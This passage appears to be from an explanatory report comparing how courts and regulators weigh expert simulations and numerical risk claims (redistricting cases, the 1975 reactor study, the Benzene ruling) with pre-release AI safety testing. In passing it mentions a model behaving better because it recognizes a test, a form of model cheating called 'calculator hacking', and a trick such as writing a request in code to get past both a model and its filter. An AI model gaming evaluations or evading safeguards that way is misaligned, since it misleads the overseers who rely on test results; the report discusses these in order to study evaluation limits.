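| A regulator picks one at random | 23% |
| A regulator picks three and follows the majority | 13% |
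| The company consults three and publishes the best opinion | 54% |
| The company consults five and publishes the best opinion | 73% |

In the last two rows, every auditor could be honest and competent, and the company gets its approval by consulting more of them. Lawyers can do the same, because federal rules usually let them keep private the opinions of experts who never testify. A rule requiring companies to name every auditor they had consulted, including any they dropped, would let a regulator see how widely they had searched for approval.

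The same arithmetic limits what a judge can learn from competing experts. If each side consults five experts, there is about a 73 percent chance that both will find someone to support them, whether 23 percent or 77 percent of experts would approve the system. A judge therefore can't infer which view most experts hold from the fact that each side has a credible expert, and has to examine what the experts did.

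### A neutral expert

Federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. They can also appoint a *special master*, a person who handles a specific task for the court. In redistricting cases, judges have mostly used neutral experts to draw a replacement after rejecting a map, so there is less evidence of how well those experts would judge a disputed simulation.

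Virginia's experience is encouraging. When its redistricting commission deadlocked in 2021, the state supreme court appointed as special masters Sean Trende, a Republican nominee who later defended Utah's Map C, and the political scientist Bernard Grofman, a Democratic nominee. They drew the maps together and reported that they had agreed on almost everything, and the court adopted their work. Trende worked for one side in Utah, but in Virginia a colleague from the other party checked every line, and both men answered to the court.

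North Carolina's experience was more mixed. In 2022 its trial judges appointed three former judges as special masters, who hired four academics to assess the legislature's revised maps. The legislators asked the court to remove two of the academics for contacting the challengers' experts. The court refused, but the request shows how hard it is to find specialists in a small field who have no ties to either side. The state supreme court later rejected the Senate map that the special masters had recommended approving.

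### Who should choose the auditor?

**The company.** A company will share more with an auditor it trusts, and sooner. The danger listed in the table grows if the auditor needs the company's future business. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the "rubber stamping" of financial auditors before the 2008 crisis. They suggest that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy might pay instead, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which would work. Utah's legislators took a similar risk when they relied on simulations by the man who had drawn their map. Dependent auditors don't always give friendly verdicts, though, and METR criticized Anthropic's survey despite the company's veto.

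Chen's work in Utah is the best argument for having opposing experts check each other's evidence, because he had both a motive to find Trende's errors and the skill to show that they mattered. But this fails if one side does nothing, as happened with Ragusa's code in South Carolina and Duchin's ensemble in Texas. In AI, the most likely critics also lack inside access, and The Midas Project had to argue from published documents. Rival companies have the skill, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but a company that expects its rival to test it next has a reason to be lenient.

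An evaluator appointed by a regulator has no client to please, and the European Commission already has the power to appoint experts to test a model. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can keep enough specialists to do most of the work, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. AISI's test suggests that a well-funded public body can do demanding work, but its testing of OpenAI's models still depends on a voluntary arrangement. Neutral experts can also be wrong, and people may be less inclined to check their work. An official evaluator who chose a low computing budget could mislead a regulator as badly as a company's auditor who did the same.

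Rule 706 guards against that by letting both sides question the judge's expert under oath and call experts of their own. An AI regulator could do something similar by giving the company and at least one independent critic the evaluator's code, settings and test records under a confidentiality agreement. Both would also get enough time and access to the model to rerun the tests before the regulator decides.

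## How have regulators and courts handled numerical risk claims, and where does the comparison fail?

A company and its critics can agree on every test result and still disagree about how small a risk those results support. If the model never failed in testing, simple arithmetic gives part of the answer.

### What a clean record can support

Suppose a model gets through 300 independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5 percent when $p$ is 1 percent. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound. After $n$ clean trials, the bound is

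$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

The first three counts appear in *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, and the fourth appears in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

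Kaur also calculates how much a clean test result should change a regulator's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 requests or to 1 in 2,000. The developer then runs AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and the model gives none. The chance of this result is 59 percent at the higher rate and 77 percent at the lower one. The regulator should now put the chance of the higher rate at about 44 percent, down from 50.

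How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one, Kaur's rule requires about 9,200 clean trials. Someone still has to choose that ratio, and *Rucho* showed how reluctant judges can be to pick such a number.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Test writers often make many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. With $m$ prompts per template and a correlation of $r$ between their results, $n$ prompts are worth roughly

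$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent trials. If 300 prompts come from 12 templates and the correlation is 0.1, they count as about 88, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent. If every version of a template always gets the same result, they count as 12, and the bound is 22 percent.

The bound also holds only for the test conditions. A model could fail often on a kind of request that testers almost never tried, and no number of clean trials would reveal it. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and an attacker's requests might look more like the benchmarks.

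Developers can usually fix the failures they have seen, so they need to know how likely a new kind is. The usual estimate, which dates from 1953, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 1,000 sessions turned up five such kinds, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 5 in 1,000. But a developer who recalculates after every session and stops at the first good result will tend to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The method requires test sessions that match real use or differ from it in a known way, and someone has to decide when two failures are of the same kind.

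### Two ways around three million trials

A company that wants to claim a risk of one in a million will probably multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards, because few companies will run three million careful trials. Suppose a model answers 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers. The combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two failures are independent. If the same trick gets past both, such as writing the request in code, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. *R-BED* recommends reporting that whole range unless the company has evidence of independence.

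Better testers can also provide more evidence from fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. But the developer has to confirm the 90 percent rate by testing the team on a model known to be unsafe. According to Kaur, developers often build such models but almost never publish the testers' success rate. The factor of nine would also overstate the evidence if the new model behaved better because it recognized the test.

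### Estimates without trials

Some of the best-known AI risk figures are personal estimates rather than trial results. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered current risks low. The two statements are compatible because his estimate is mostly about models that don't exist yet. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor).

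Figures like these express a degree of belief and can barely be tested against experience. Someone who puts the risk over a decade at 10 percent and someone who puts it at 1 percent both expect humanity to survive. If it does, an observer who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should still give the pessimist a 48 percent chance of being right. Hubinger's figure also covers all AI developers over ten years, so a judge couldn't use it to decide whether one company took too much risk with one model.

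Risk models break such a figure into parts that people can argue about separately. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. They first estimated these four quantities without AI, then asked how the estimates would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts estimated the changes for one kind of attack, and language models imitating experts did so for the rest. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of the time increased the expected damage.

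The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and multiplying the estimates increases the uncertainty. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. If all four are wrong by that much in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81. Splitting the total into separate estimates still helps two experts who disagree about it find out which estimate they disagree about.

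### One in five billion

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 traced how nuclear reactor accidents could unfold from one equipment failure to the next and combined the probabilities of the steps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. After Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study's summary was misleading, the NRC appointed a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

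Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities in the reactor study they reviewed were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. It had too little data and used some wrong statistical methods. It also didn't properly account for *common-cause failures*, in which a single event disables several safeguards at once. An AI equivalent would be a trick that gets past both a model and its filter. But the study also didn't account for operators improvising during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous than they were. Reviewers had struggled to check any of this because they couldn't follow the calculations.

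In January 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff to point out how hard it is to trust estimates far below what experience can confirm. Experience was limited, and by the same reasoning as in the table of clean trials, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown would support a bound of only about 1 in 100 per year.

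The NRC kept the method, mainly for comparing designs and ranking the ways an accident could start. The study's ranking of dangers proved useful even though its overall figure did not. It had found that small leaks, disruptions to normal operation and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a disruption, a stuck valve that leaked coolant and operator mistakes partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

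Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defended the study, argued that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high, but conceded that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The NRC now uses calculated probabilities alongside engineers' judgment, giving the probabilities a more modest role than the 1975 announcement did.

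### Two uncertain numbers at the Supreme Court

Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but its policy was to set limits for carcinogens as low as feasible. It also presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe without clear proof, which in effect required industry to prove safety.

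In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to throw out OSHA's new limit on workplace benzene exposure. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, held that OSHA first had to find that benzene posed a significant risk at existing exposure levels. He added, in a part of the opinion that only two others joined, that OSHA had to show this was more likely than not. Unlike some other laws on toxic substances, the Occupational Safety and Health Act did not require companies to prove safety.

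Stevens said this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket." OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor.

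Industry had already given OSHA an estimate that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers, which is half the risk Stevens gave as an example of one worth acting on. OSHA declined to rely on the estimate and never found that a risk of that size was significant. It might have had a better chance of winning if it had used the industry's estimate instead of defending a policy that made such estimates irrelevant.

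The justices were more lenient toward an assumption that nobody could verify. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would never leak once it was sealed in permanent storage. The agency admitted that water might get in, and it described the evidence that a suitable site would be found as "tentative but favorable." An appeals court objected that the boards could not take this uncertainty into account.

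In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), all eight justices who took part sided with the NRC. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons:

- The NRC used the assumption only to estimate environmental effects in individual licensing decisions, not to choose a way of storing waste.
- Zero was one entry in a table that deliberately overstated other releases. For example, the table assumed that all radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site.
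- Judges should be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

The second reason holds only if the overstatement is large enough to cover a possible leak. The NRC's staff had modeled a leak and found the consequences insignificant, so the Court had some basis for accepting that reason. The forecast looks worse now, because the United States still has no permanent site for the waste from its commercial reactors.

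The NRC won despite relying on a doubtful number because it had disclosed the doubts and explained why they didn't change its decision, whereas OSHA had not made the finding its law required. The laws also differed, since the NRC only had to consider and disclose environmental effects.

### Review after *Loper Bright*

Federal judges used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They still defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices if the agency considered the evidence and explained itself reasonably. In a case like *Benzene*, a judge would decide whether the law requires the agency to find a significant risk, and the agency would have more freedom to decide whether 1 in 2,000 is significant.

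Agencies can still lose in court when they don't explain their decisions adequately. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices suspended an air-pollution plan because the agency hadn't adequately answered an objection about what would happen if some states dropped out. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), it sided with the Food and Drug Administration, which had refused to approve companies' flavored e-cigarettes. By law, the companies had to show that selling their products was appropriate for protecting public health, so this is the closest of these cases to a regulator judging a safety case.

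Judge Gibson heard six experts herself in a redistricting trial and decided whom to believe. In a challenge to a federal regulation, by contrast, the agency has already weighed the experts, and the judge mostly reviews its written record. A company or critic who wants to expose a flaw in the other side's simulation would have to do so during the agency's proceedings. *Loper Bright* applies only to federal agencies, and state regulators and the European Commission answer to other courts under other rules.

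### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is the burden of proof. The presumption of good faith reflects a judgment that wrongly accusing a legislature is worse than leaving a suspect map in place. When a catastrophe is possible, most people would consider allowing an unsafe release worse than delaying a safe one, as in Kaur's example, where an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay. The kind of evidence that failed in *Alexander* or in Texas might therefore be enough to stop a release if the developer had to prove safety. Regulators can't learn from the redistricting cases how much doubt to tolerate, but the lesson about ruling out other explanations still applies. The difference is smaller under laws like California's, where the state must prove a violation.

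Experts can also sample maps because someone has written down the rules for a valid one, but nobody has an agreed list of the ways people will use an AI model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, came closest to a substitute. They took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, counted 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared the counts with what happened after release. When a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Their worst forecast was for a kind of cheating they call "calculator hacking." They expected it 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and it occurred 35.2 times.

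Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment differed from the real product, a difference the researchers think engineers can reduce. The method still relies on past users, and someone planning an attack will look for requests that nobody has tried. Voters, by contrast, don't move in order to defeat a redistricting expert's model. But the researchers could check their forecasts after release, whereas nobody can observe the maps a neutral legislature would have drawn. So regulators can require a written forecast before release and a published comparison afterward, a check that redistricting judges did not have.

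Elections come every two years and produce thousands of precinct results, so a bad assumption about a map can show up quickly, as it did in Utah. An AI catastrophe may have no precedent, and ten years without one, treated as ten independent trials, would rule out only annual risks above about 26 percent. An absolute figure for a rare catastrophe will therefore depend mostly on assumptions, as the reactor study's did. Comparisons between two designs or two sets of safeguards are more reliable, because errors that affect both partly cancel out. Regulators can also count smaller failures that might precede a catastrophe, such as the losses of control in California's suit against OpenAI.

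Judges' politics may explain some redistricting rulings better than the quality of the evidence does. North Carolina's high court reversed itself after an election changed its majority, and Pennsylvania's court split along party lines. In *Alexander* and *Callais*, the six justices appointed by Republicans outvoted the three appointed by Democrats.

A judge's party and honest reading of the law often predict the same vote, so the informative cases are those where a judge voted against the party that appointed or nominated them. Ohio's Republican chief justice repeatedly voted to strike down Republican maps. In Texas, Judge Brown, a Trump appointee, blocked a map that Trump wanted. In *Milligan*, two Republican appointees sided with the Black voters. These votes show that party doesn't explain everything, but there are too few of them to measure how much it explains.

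Trial judges usually believed the simulations, whatever they decided about the law, so the lessons about earning judges' trust are safer to apply to AI than a tally of which side won. Technical regulation can divide judges too. The Supreme Court was unanimous in *Baltimore Gas* and *Wages* but split five to four in *Benzene* and *Ohio v. EPA*.
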